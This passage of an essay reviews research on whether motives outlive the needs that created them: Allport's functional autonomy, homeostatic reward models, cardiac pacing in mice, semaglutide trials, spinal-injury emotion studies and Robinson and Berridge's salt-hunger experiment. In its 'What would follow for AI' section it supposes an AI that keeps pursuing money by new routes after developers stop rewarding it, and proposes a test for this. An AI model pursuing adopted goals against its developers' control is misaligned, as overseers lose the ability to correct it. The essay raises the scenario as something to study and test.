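Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with another standard test, in which responding prevents the reward from arriving. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that a phone game did produce habits, and produced more of them with longer training. The people most engaged in the game were the most likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards. If this holds outside the game, habit is least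 likely to explain people who are devoted to what they do, and they are the people Allport most wanted to explain.

### Puzzles without a prize

Around 1950, the American psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with parts such as pins, hooks and hasps. The monkeys learned to take it apart with no reward except the activity itself. When the researchers added food, the monkeys' performance got worse. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, separate from hunger and thirst.

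If an activity is rewarding in itself, it should continue when every other reason for doing it is removed. The monkeys' interest fits this prediction, but it does not show a motive outgrowing a need, because there is no sign that it ever served one. Byrnes could count it as another innate drive. Allport's example of a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour, then stays absorbed in the subject for life, does not show a change of motive either. The student may always have been disposed to enjoy the subject and only discovered it because of the timetable. To show that the motive itself had changed, Allport would have needed to measure the student's interest before the course and rule out such a disposition.

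### Goals that create their own reward

A program that plays Atari games receives its reward directly from the score. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that the natural world has no such score. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox".

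Evolution could have built in how much food and water are worth to an animal when it is hungry or thirsty. Other cases are harder, since a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and nothing to a vegetarian. An engineer could treat nervousness and moral convictions as part of the situation and let the reward depend on them, as Millidge does with hunger. But someone would still have to specify the reward function and explain how a conviction comes to affect it.

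Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn new set points. Alongside hunger and thirst, a person might keep track of money, health or moral worth, each with a current level and a desired one. As in Keramati and Gutkin's equation, reward is progress towards the desired levels, but the variables include goals as well as bodily needs. If a student is three exams away from becoming a lawyer and passes one, her distance from the goal falls from 3 to 2 and she gets a reward of 1, although her body is no better off.

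The proposal also makes planning easier. A standard planner would have to compare the total reward of an enormous number of possible careers. The student instead picks one, sees that she needs to get into law school, and works back from there to decide whether to go out tonight. This sounds much more like how people choose careers.

The evidence for this view is limited. In one experiment, Juechems and colleagues had people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and paid them according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended on what was on offer and which animal they were short of. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex followed how much a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. This shows that the brain can track distance from a goal. But people were paid for keeping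 the zoo balanced, so the experiment cannot show that they reward themselves for reaching goals of their own.

Juechems and Summerfield also cite New York taxi drivers who seemed to go home once they had earned a set amount, even on busy days. That would be a clear case of a set point for money. But the economist Henry Farber later analysed records of many more taxi trips and found that drivers generally work more when earnings are high.

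The largest gap is where the goals come from. Juechems and Summerfield recognize that it would be circular to say people choose goals for their reward if the reward consists of getting closer to those goals. They suggest that simple needs may lead to simple goals, which lead to more complicated ones, and that friends and advertising also play a part. They admit that "we do not know how goals are computed" and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. If goals always depend on a chain of needs, the student should lose interest in law once she no longer needs an income. Allport would expect her to stay interested, and the equation is consistent with either outcome.

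### Refusing food to the death

In 1981, ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death, after 46 to 73 days without food. Their demands included the right to wear their own clothes and to refuse prison work. Their refusal to eat is a challenge to the view that bodily needs come first.

The psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy of needs puts food and water at the bottom, treated martyrs as an exception. He suggested that people whose basic needs were met early in life can tolerate going without later. This may explain how someone could bear starvation, but not why they would choose it.

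Of the four mechanisms, only an adopted goal fits the hunger striker well. Refusing meals goes against a lifelong habit, and starving isn't enjoyable. Allport's closest example is Louis Pasteur, who was at times so absorbed in his research that he was oblivious to food and sleep. Forgetting to eat is much easier to explain than refusing to, because a distracted scientist has stopped noticing hunger, while a hunger striker has to turn down meals.

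A defender of homeostasis could point out that hunger strikers often stop feeling hungry after the first few days. That makes it easier to keep refusing food, but the prisoners still had to get through the early days, and they later kept refusing even though they knew that eating would save them.

The defender could also borrow the idea of learned set points. Suppose drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of two deviations, one for food and one for the cause. The cause is 10 units from its set point while the prisoner holds out, and would be 12 units away if he gave in. If he gave in and ate enough to remove his food deficit, his drive would be 144. Holding out keeps his drive below 144 until his food deficit passes about 10.2. If his body fails at a deficit of 9, he dies without ever having preferred to eat. If it could survive to 11, he gives in before it fails. So the theory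 can accommodate a fatal hunger strike, but only because the theorist is free to choose how much the cause matters, and by then bodily needs no longer come first in any interesting sense.

Hunger strikes rarely end in death. Those that do show that an adopted goal can override hunger, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

### Hidden drives and continuing rewards

The main objection to functional autonomy is that some other reward may have replaced the original one. The hunger strikers had comrades who admired them, and if Byrnes is right about social drives, even imagining that admiration would have been rewarding. Caring for a baby may trigger an evolved attachment, in which case Allport's mother would be acting on an innate drive that appeared late. The workman may feel proud, and the miser may still be afraid of poverty.

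Allport knew a behaviourist version of this objection. An angler who has always fished in fine weather might feel like fishing whenever the barometer rises, because the weather has become a cue. Allport replied that this account makes a person's interests depend on chance, whereas people with a strong interest seek out things that sustain it. This was a fair reply to the behaviourists of his day, but it is weaker against modern reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn what is valuable and then plan how to get it.

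Some evidence could separate the explanations.

- If a reward is still maintaining the motive, removing that reward should weaken it over time. A researcher could ask craftsmen to make parts that will be sealed inside a machine, under no one's name, and see whether their standards slip over several months.
- If a different innate drive has taken over, meeting that drive in another way should reduce the motive. A banker who misses company should long for the sea less once he has good friends ashore.
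- If the motive is an adopted goal, people should find new means when someone blocks the usual ones, and lose interest if they come to reject the goal, even though the activity is as pleasant as before.

The craftsmen might still be proud of work that nobody sees. If a critic counts pride in meeting one's own standards as a continuing reward, no experiment of this kind will reveal a motive that lacks a reward. But this pride depends on the standards the person has adopted, so the critic has conceded much of what Allport wanted. The remaining question is whether the capacity for pride is innate, and Allport could accept that it is.

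It is very plausible that adult motives often outlive the particular need that started them. The evidence that any of them are independent of every innate reward is weak, and none of the experiments with rats, snacks or puzzles tests this second claim.

### What would follow for AI

If most human values are of this kind, giving an AI simulated hunger and thirst would reproduce one source of values but very few of the values themselves. An agent's values would depend heavily on its history, including which goals it had picked up from others. Lacking a body would then be less of an obstacle, because an agent could hold a value without ever having had the need that first gave rise to it. Language models, for instance, might learn such values from human text.

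It would also be harder to control an AI through its rewards. Suppose a program learns to collect money because money helps with its tasks, and its developers later stop rewarding those tasks. If collecting money has become a habit, it should stop when the situation changes enough. If it has become a goal, the program will look for new ways to get money when the old ones fail, which is much more dangerous. Developers could test for this by blocking the program's usual way of getting money and checking whether it looks for another.

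Hunger strikes are a problem for Millidge's argument that the hypothalamus shows how a simple controller can govern a complex learner. The prisoners on hunger strike had a hypothalamus like everyone else's, but it did not make them eat. An AI with easily satisfied needs, as Pihlakas recommends, might likewise adopt a goal that overrode those needs.

But developers would also want autonomy in a trustworthy AI. Allport's workman works carefully even when nobody checks his work or when he would earn more by cutting corners. An AI that had made honesty its own standard in the same way would stay honest after the rewards for honesty stopped. Nobody knows how people adopt one standard rather than another, so engineers have no process to copy.

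## Do signals from the body change what people and animals feel and want?

If adult motives can persist after the needs they came from are gone, they might also persist after the loss of signals from the body. Damasio, Seth and Barrett would expect this loss to do some harm, because in their theories the brain keeps track of the body through feelings. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the signals or by studying people who have lost some of them.

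Such experiments could support three conclusions. The weakest is that bodily signals are one of several influences on feelings. A stronger one is that feelings depend on these signals, so a person who stopped receiving them would stop feeling. The strongest is that a mind that never had such signals could not want anything. Only the strongest would rule out wants in a disembodied learner, and it is by far the hardest to test.

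### A racing heart in safe and risky places

Fear makes the heart race, but testing whether a racing heart makes an animal afraid is hard because drugs that speed up the heart have other effects too. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, controlled the heart with light instead. They used a virus to give the heart muscle cells of mice a light-sensitive protein, then fitted each mouse with a vest that held a small lamp against its chest. Each flash triggered a heartbeat. The light drove the heart at 900 beats a minute, compared with a normal rate of 660, in half-second bursts with a second and a half between them.

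The mice did not seem to mind the pacing itself. When the light came on in only one half of a box, they spent as much time there as in the other half. But in a raised maze with both walled and exposed arms, the paced mice spent less time in the exposed arms than control mice (16 mice in each group). Pacing at 660 beats a minute had no such effect.

Another experiment tested how much risk the mice would take to get water. Both the paced mice and the control mice had gone without water, and they pressed a lever for it equally fast when there was no danger. Then the researchers replaced the water with a mild shock on one press in ten. The control mice carried on much as before, but the paced mice slowed down, and three of the eight gave up before finishing their 50 presses.

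Pacing also made neurons fire more in the posterior insula, a part of the cortex that receives signals from the internal organs. When Hsueh and colleagues silenced this area, all six paced mice finished the session that included shocks, compared with one of six paced mice whose insula worked normally. The mice with a silenced insula still pressed more slowly than they did without shocks, so silencing it removed only part of the effect. It did not make unpaced mice any bolder, which suggests that it blocked the heartbeat's influence rather than just calming the animals. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made no difference.

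This is good evidence that a bodily signal can change a tradeoff. It also fits the idea that the brain interprets the body in context, since the same heartbeat changed behaviour only where there was something to fear. It is less certain that the mice felt afraid, because the experiment measured caution. Pacing also lowers blood pressure, but Hsueh and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because drugs that lower blood pressure tend to reduce anxiety or leave it unchanged.

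### Panic without an amygdala

When a person cannot breathe, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and causes most of the urge to gasp for air. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (Griez, Colasanti and colleagues, 2007), 64 healthy people inhaled air containing 0, 9, 17.5 or 35% carbon dioxide. The more carbon dioxide they inhaled, the worse they felt, and the feelings they described matched the psychiatric definition of panic.

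A rare condition called Urbach–Wiethe disease can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala is important for learning what to fear, and one patient without it could not learn to react to a signal that something unpleasant was coming. Yet according to *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder*, such patients can panic when they inhale carbon dioxide, and seem to do so more often than people with an intact amygdala. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* cites this as evidence that the response involves mechanisms beyond the amygdala.

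There are only a handful of these patients, but a signal about the body's internal state can apparently cause terror in people who have lost much of their ability to learn fear of things outside them. This does not show that nerves from the body are needed to cause this terror, because carbon dioxide travels to the brain in the blood and the brain has its own sensors for it.

Neither the volunteers nor the paced mice were in the danger that the signal usually indicates, yet the signal still had its effect. This counts against the view that real vulnerability gives feelings their force. Damasio could reply that only creatures that can suffocate would have evolved such a signal, but then vulnerability would explain why the signal evolved, not how it works now.

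### A fullness signal and the desire for alcohol

Drugs such as semaglutide, used for diabetes and obesity, let researchers test whether a signal connected with hunger affects other wants. They mimic GLP-1, a hormone released by the small intestine that reduces appetite. Some people who took them reported drinking less alcohol, and researchers have since run several trials.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 people with both alcohol use disorder and obesity. Everyone was offered talking therapy. Half also received weekly semaglutide injections for 26 weeks, and the other half received a placebo. The researchers counted days on which a man drank at least 60 grams of alcohol, or a woman at least 48. The share of such days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with the placebo.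 Adjusted for how much people drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo. A blood test for recent drinking supported people's own reports.

Other trials have given more mixed results. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) tested low doses in people who were not trying to drink less. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports on Joseph Schacht's trial of semaglutide tablets. In an earlier trial of exenatide, an older drug of the same type, fewer than half of the patients finished, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*.

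| Trial | People | What fell more than with placebo | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide injections, 26 weeks | 127 (58 finished) | Drinking among people with obesity | Heavy drinking days overall |
| Semaglutide injections, 9 weeks (Hendershot and colleagues) | 48 | Drinks per drinking day, craving, and alcohol drunk in a laboratory session (25 people) | Number of drinking days |
| Semaglutide injections, 26 weeks (Klausen and colleagues) | 108 | Heavy drinking days, craving | Cigarettes per day (31 smokers) |
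| Semaglutide tablets, 8 weeks (AJMC) | 50 | Heavy drinking days, everyday craving | Craving set off by a drink in the laboratory |

The main outcome of Schacht's trial was craving. Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) explains that people held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes, then rated their craving by answering a single question, which may have been too crude a measure.

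Semaglutide probably reduces the desire for alcohol, at least in people who are overweight. This may be because alcohol contains calories, and the drug reduces the desire for it as it does for food. Klausen and colleagues did not record what people ate, but they found that people on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more. In Schacht's trial, however, people who used cannabis also used it on fewer days, and cannabis is not a source of calories.

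Nausea is another complication, because it can put people off drinking and can also reveal who is getting the drug. In the 26-week semaglutide trial, 57% of those on the drug had nausea, compared with 7% on the placebo. Klausen and colleagues consider nausea an unlikely explanation because it was mostly temporary.

The results are also hard to explain with Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which an unmet need lowers the reward from everything else. A signal of fullness should then make other rewards *more* attractive. If alcohol meets some need other than hunger, semaglutide should increase the desire for it. Counting alcohol as a food would avoid this problem, but it would not explain the results for cannabis. Byrnes proposes that specific connections between circuits determine which drives suppress which. His idea fits these results better, though it makes fewer predictions.

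This doesn't show that signals from the gut control the desire for alcohol. The brain makes GLP-1 too, including in areas involved in reward, and in animals the drugs reduce drinking only if they stimulate receptors in the brain. Semaglutide also stays in the body for weeks, whereas the natural hormone breaks down within minutes. The drug may therefore be imitating one of the brain's own signals, more strongly and for longer than any meal could.

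### Emotion after a spinal injury

Adding a signal can show that it influences feeling, but testing whether feeling depends on the signal requires removing it. In 1884 the American psychologist William James proposed that an emotion *is* the perception of changes in the body, such as trembling or a pounding heart. Walter Cannon objected that cats still behaved emotionally after losing their entire sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. But the cats might have behaved this way without feeling any emotion, and they could not report whether they felt it.

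Studying people with spinal cord injuries can help show whether signals from the body change feelings, because a higher injury cuts the brain off from more of the body. Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, interviewed 25 men whose injuries ranged from the neck to the base of the spine. Most said they felt less anger, fear and sexual excitement than before their injuries, and the losses tended to be greater after higher injuries. All five men with neck injuries reported less fear, four of them much less. One had dropped a cigarette in bed where he could barely reach it, and was surprised that he did not feel afraid. Another said that before a hard exam he would call himself afraid, but without the shakiness and hollow stomach he used to have.

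Almost all the men also said they cried or felt a lump in the throat more easily, for example when saying goodbye. This may support James's view, because the nerves that control tears, the face and the throat mostly leave the brain above the spinal cord.

Hohmann was paraplegic himself and knew all the men well. Some of them had told an earlier interviewer that little had changed, and explained that they could be open with Hohmann because "you are one of us". They may have been more honest with him, or more inclined to give the answers he expected, since he already believed that such injuries dull emotion. They were also comparing their feelings with memories that were typically 11 years old.

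Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to avoid these problems. They trained assistants to do the interviews and asked separately about the bodily side of an emotion, such as shaky hands, and the mental side, such as a sense of having no control. Of their 37 patients, 23 could remember two comparable frights, one before the injury and one after. The average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1. When all the patients rated how their emotions had changed, the averages on 18 of 20 scales pointed towards stronger, faster, longer or more frequent emotion. Patients with neck injuries gave similar answers.

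However, the average score for the bodily side of fear was 7.6 both before and after the injury. If the patients still noticed as much in their bodies, the averages cannot show that fear survives without bodily sensations. Comparing patients with one another is more useful. Those with higher injuries had lost more of the bodily side of fear but had no clear loss on the mental side. This suggests that the thoughts and urges in fear depend little on sensations from below the injury, although 23 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Paralysis may also give people more to fear, which could hide some dulling of the emotion.

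Later work does report some loss. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a study of people whose spinal cords functioned as if completely severed. They recognised emotions in other people's faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes.

These patients still received some signals from their bodies. As Damasio pointed out to Nautilus, the vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut straight to the brainstem, bypassing the spinal cord. Nerves from the face and head bypass it too, and the blood still brings hormones, glucose and carbon dioxide to the brain. Someone with a broken neck can still feel hungry or short of breath.

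Damasio's theory also allows for feelings without a bodily reaction at the time. *Unconscious knowledge* describes his "as-if body loop", in which the brain reproduces the effect of a bodily reaction without involving the body. An adult who lost bodily signals might rely on this loop for years. The idea makes the theory compatible with Bermond and colleagues' results, but much harder to refute. Functionalists could also use the idea, because a machine could perhaps run a similar loop without ever having had a body.

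### Gut feelings in a card game

Damasio applied the same theory to decisions. His somatic marker hypothesis holds that people come to associate options with their bodily reactions to past outcomes, and that these reactions help them choose. The main evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, described in *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay about $100 a card and two pay about $50, but the $100 decks also carry bigger losses. On average, a player has a net loss of $250 for every ten cards from a $100 deck and a net gain of $250 for every ten from a $50 deck.

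Healthy players usually move towards the modest decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, tend to keep choosing the generous ones, even though their intelligence and memory are normal. In 1997, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the generous decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to choose from one. The patients did not sweat in anticipation. The bodily reaction seemed to guide the healthy players before they understood the game.

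Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains that Bechara and colleagues had asked players open questions about what they knew and felt. Maia and McClelland considered these questions too vague, so they asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate what it would pay on average. Players who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better, so they may simply have acted on that knowledge.

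Defenders reply that somatic markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*. That is fair, but the 1997 result was so persuasive because the markers seemed to be unconscious. If players already know that a deck is bad, their sweating may be an effect of that knowledge. The patients' choices do not settle the matter either, because the patients had lost brain tissue, not the signals from their bodies. The bad decks look good at first, so these patients may just be slow to change their minds.

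*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review that strongly opposes Damasio, calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotion "rather overwhelming". This goes too far if it means that bodily signals have little influence, given the paced mice and the effects of carbon dioxide. It is a more reasonable criticism of the claim that emotions cannot occur without a bodily reaction.

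### The brainstem, and minds that never had a body

Damasio told Nautilus that in every patient he and his colleagues had studied who had completely lost consciousness, the damage was in the brainstem. Large injuries to the cortex also impair consciousness, though he thinks they do so differently. Since the brainstem receives signals from all over the body, he concludes that consciousness comes from feelings of the body's state.

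The brainstem also keeps the rest of the brain awake, so damage there could end consciousness whether or not consciousness depends on the brainstem's information about the body. To support Damasio's explanation, researchers would need patients who had lost that information but kept the brainstem's arousal systems. Such patients would be hard to find because the two systems lie close together.

None of these studies tests whether a mind without bodily signals could have wants. Every patient grew up with a body, and the conscious patients still received many of its signals. People who go blind as adults can often picture things for years afterwards, but that does not show that they could have done so if they had never seen. Wants that survive a spinal injury might likewise depend on what the brain learned from the body earlier in life.

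People born unable to feel pain come closer to the case of a learner that never had bodily signals. They often injure themselves badly, but they still want food, company and much else, so a person can have wants without ever having felt pain. A child who lacked all bodily signals from birth could not be kept alive, so human patients will probably never show whether wants can develop without any of them.

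## Salt hunger: how a new bodily deficit changes wants without new learning

Nobody can raise an animal without bodily signals, but researchers can give an animal a bodily signal it has never had. Sodium is convenient for this because laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food and normally never run short. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to avoid a cue for salt, then made them need salt for the first time.

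### The lever that led to salt

Each of the 12 rats had a tube in its mouth, because rats usually refuse to drink salt water as strong as the experiment required. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the tube delivered a squirt of 9% salt water, about three times as salty as the sea. After another lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, the tube delivered a squirt of sugar water. After a third lever, it delivered nothing. Pressing the levers didn't affect what the rats received.

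After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some backed up against the far wall. One night the researchers injected them with furosemide, which makes the kidneys excrete sodium, and deoxycorticosterone, which mimics a hormone the body releases when sodium runs low. The next day the rats saw the levers without any liquid, so they could not discover that salt now tasted good.

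The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one, so depletion had not simply made them restless. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have taught the rats to find metal levers attractive. That could explain why they nibbled metal, but not why they chose the salt lever.

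The researchers also filmed the rats' faces. While the salt lever was out, most of the rats licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good. When they received the salt water later that day, these reactions were 40 times as common as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Tasting the salt water did not make the lever more attractive. Once the rats' sodium had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the test.

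The lever was not salty, so nibbling it did nothing to relieve the deficit. This supports Berridge's view that a need works mainly by making things attractive. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, add evidence from other rats in the study, whose brains the researchers examined for a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. In the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives dopamine, salt depletion alone raised this protein at most a third as much as depletion and the lever together.

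### Why one stored value per lever is not enough

A simple reinforcement learner stores one value, $V$, for each lever. After each trial it moves that value part of the way towards the reward it received:

$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

Suppose the salty squirt is worth −5 and the learning rate α is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever's value is almost −5. The formula doesn't include salt depletion, so the value is still −5 when the lever comes out the next day, and the learner avoids it. No squirt follows, so the reward is 0 and the value rises to −4.5. After ten such trials it is about −1.7. More trials would bring the value closer to 0, but it could not become positive unless the learner tasted salt again.

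Giving the learner a sodium reading as an extra input would not solve this. The reading was normal throughout training, so the learner could not have learned what a low one means. A neural network would still output some number for a low reading, but nothing would make that number positive for the salt lever in particular.

Making the reward depend on the body is not enough either. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, modelled salt appetite with Keramati and Gutkin's reward, so salt rewards a depleted agent and punishes a satisfied one. The model reproduces some odd results, such as that salt water put directly into depleted mice's stomachs hardly reduces how much they drink, while a constant salty taste does. But the agent still stores one value for drinking and corrects it after each drink. A depleted agent that started with no preference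 took about 20 rounds to reach the point where it drank almost every time. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that real animals can switch at once and that their model may need another mechanism.

### Rescaling the stored value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, leave the learned value alone and adjust it when the cue reappears. Incentive salience is their term for the pull that makes a cue or reward "wanted", which they distinguish from the pleasure of getting it. In their model, the pull of a cue is

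$$\tilde V(s_t)=\tilde r(r_t,\kappa)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here κ (kappa) is a positive number that depends on the state of the body. It is 1 if the body is in the same state as during training, higher if the animal has an appetite for the reward, and lower if it has had enough. The adjusted reward $\tilde r$ is either $\kappa r_t$ or $r_t+\log\kappa$.

Multiplying by κ can make a sugar cue more or less attractive, but it can't make a negative value positive, whereas adding a term that depends on κ can. If the salt lever's learned value is −1.3 and κ rises to 5, the lever gains about 1.6 to reach 0.3. *Neural Networks With Motivation* describes a simpler rule that multiplies the value of salt by −1 normally and by +1 during a shortage. Zhang and colleagues avoid negative multipliers because such multipliers reverse the order of the options, so the most disgusting of three salt solutions would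 become the best.

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used sounds instead of levers. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which passes on reward signals, fired strongly at the sound for sugar but not at the sound for salt. After the rats were depleted of salt, but before they had tasted any in that state, the neurons fired at least as much at the salt sound as at the sugar sound. However, a firing rate cannot fall below zero, so Zhang and colleagues accept that the salt sound's value in these neurons may have risen from zero. In that case, multiplying would be enough to explain the change.

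The model has two weaknesses. It needs separate values of κ for salt, food and water, so the rat must remember that the lever was paired with *salt*, not just that it is bad. Robinson and Berridge accept this. The model also does not calculate κ from the amount of sodium missing, so it cannot predict how depleted a rat must be before it approaches the lever.

### Predicting the taste and judging it afresh

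If the rat remembers what the lever leads to, it may not need the old value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the lever makes the rat expect a strong salty taste, which its brain then evaluates according to the body's current state.

Ordinary planning would not produce this change, because it values salt by past experience, and the rat's past experience of salt was only disgust. Dayan and Berridge describe the planner's options as a tree whose leaves are outcomes with known values, and point out that it has no leaf for pleasant saltiness. The new evaluation has to come from something the rat was born with.

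Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic theory could explain the experiment if the brain applied their reward formula to the *expected* salt as soon as the lever appeared, without waiting for the salt to arrive. Suppose the drive is the square of the sodium deviation, and the rat expects a squirt to deliver 2 units. At the set point, the squirt would raise the drive from 0 to 4, so it is worth −4. With a deficit of 4, it would lower the drive from 16 to 4, so it is worth 12.

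The expectation seems to depend on taste. Depleted rats like lithium chloride as much as table salt because sodium taste fibres respond to both, even though lithium does not restore sodium. Duriez and colleagues gave their simulated rats the same initial estimate for the two salts. They drank both about equally, and their learning signals, like dopamine release in real rats, responded to sodium and lithium but not to potassium. The model predicts that depleted rats with access only to lithium will eventually learn to stop drinking it.

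### Keeping a separate value for each kind of reward

Millidge's algorithm, called reward bases, gets the same result without planning. The learner grades each outcome on several scales at once and stores a separate value for each scale. Needs set the weights when it is time to act:

$$V(s)=\sum_i w_i V_i(s)$$

Suppose the salt lever is worth −5 on a taste scale and +8 on a sodium scale. The taste weight stays at 1, and the sodium weight rises from 0 to 1 as the rat becomes depleted.

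| Lever | Taste value | Sodium value | Total, sodium weight 0 | Total, sodium weight 0.5 | Total, sodium weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | −5 | 8 | −5 | −1 | 3 |
| Sugar | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The salt lever becomes attractive when the weight passes 0.625, while the appeal of the other two levers stays the same, much as in the experiment. The rat learned the +8 during training, when sodium was worth nothing to it. Each scale can use the simple learning rule that failed with a single value.

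The shortcut is exact only if the animal's behaviour stays the same. In a maze, the stored sodium values would reflect the routes the rat took when it did not need salt, and the rat might now do better on a different route.

The rats' facial reactions also don't fit these numbers. With a fixed taste value of −5, salt would be worth having despite being disgusting, like medicine, but the depleted rats mostly seemed to enjoy it. The need for sodium would therefore have to reduce the weight on disgust as well as raise the weight on sodium.

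An experiment could test whether rats rely on reward bases or prediction. Researchers could teach well-fed rats that a tone leads to a lever and the lever leads to salt. They would then present the lever without the tone and follow it with sugar water. Finally, they would deplete the rats of sodium and play the tone. If the tone has its own stored sodium value, depletion should make the rats want what it signals more strongly. If the rats instead predict what follows the tone, they should expect sugar, and depletion should make little difference.

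### What dopamine neurons do

Dopamine neurons also respond to salt according to need. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded these neurons in six rats that heard a tone and then received either sugar water or salt water. When the rats had enough sodium, salt lowered the neurons' activity below its resting level. After sodium depletion, salt raised their activity more than sugar did. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, found similarly quick and selective changes after rats had eaten their fill of one food.

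However, these neurons may not cause the change. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, depleted rats still wanted salt just as much. They concluded that the change must begin elsewhere in the brain.

Responses to cues are even harder to explain by dopamine. Duriez and colleagues report that dopamine neurons respond to a salt cue as a predictor of reward only after the animal has experienced many pairings of the cue with salt while depleted. Robinson and Berridge's rats had no such experience, yet they approached the lever at once. They may not have needed a burst of dopamine to do so, though nobody recorded dopamine release in those rats.

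Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, studied the reverse change, from salt depletion to satiation. As depleted rats received salt, their dopamine response dropped sharply just before they stopped reacting to salt as a treat. This happened only after they had received about as much sodium as depletion usually removes. Keramati and Gutkin's preferred exponents imply that each dose should be worth a little less than the last. A sudden drop looks more like the version of their model with both exponents at 1, in which salt keeps its full value until the deficit is gone.

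### What the genome can build in

Byrnes argues that the genome can attach value to a situation that the animal has never found rewarding. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he proposes that the learning part of the rat's brain predicts salt and sends the prediction to the hypothalamus and brainstem. An innate circuit there, which needs no information about levers, follows a rule like "if I'm short of salt, salt is good", so the same prediction produces a different response when the rat is depleted.

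Rats often fail to make this kind of switch. Dickinson and colleagues found this with hunger, and Byrnes describes a similar failure with thirst. When rats trained while hungry were later thirsty, they favoured a lever for sugar water over a chain for food pellets only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because their own rats were responding to a signal, whereas the other rats had to choose an action based on what it had been worth in the past.

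Byrnes thinks the delay matters more. The lever went back in after eight seconds, and the salty squirt arrived at that moment. In the thirst experiment, the rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap, and he suggests that predictions of bodily events fade over even a few steps. In a related study, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when they were full, but rarely opened the flap. This supports Byrnes, although the smell of food behind the flap may have contributed. Researchers could test his explanation by adding a delay between the salt lever and the squirt, as long as the rats still learned to avoid the lever before depletion.

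One objection to drawing lessons for AI is that evolution selected rats for reproducing, not for balancing their sodium. Rats have no concept of reproductive fitness, so evolution did not give them the goal of reproductive fitness. The desire for salt also looks simple to us, but very complicated machinery produces it. Byrnes replies that he is comparing the programmer to the genome, not to evolution. A programmer could deliberately write circuits like the ones the genome builds.

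This answers the objection about evolution, but salt is still an unusually easy case. An innate circuit can recognise salt through the tongue's dedicated sodium detectors, but there is no similar detector for honesty.

### What an artificial learner would need

To match the rats, an artificial learner would need a reading of its sodium level and a memory linking the lever to salt, formed while salt was still useless to it. It would also need a rule for combining the two, which the designer would have to supply before the first shortage. The rule could rescale a stored value, evaluate a predicted taste or reweight separate values.

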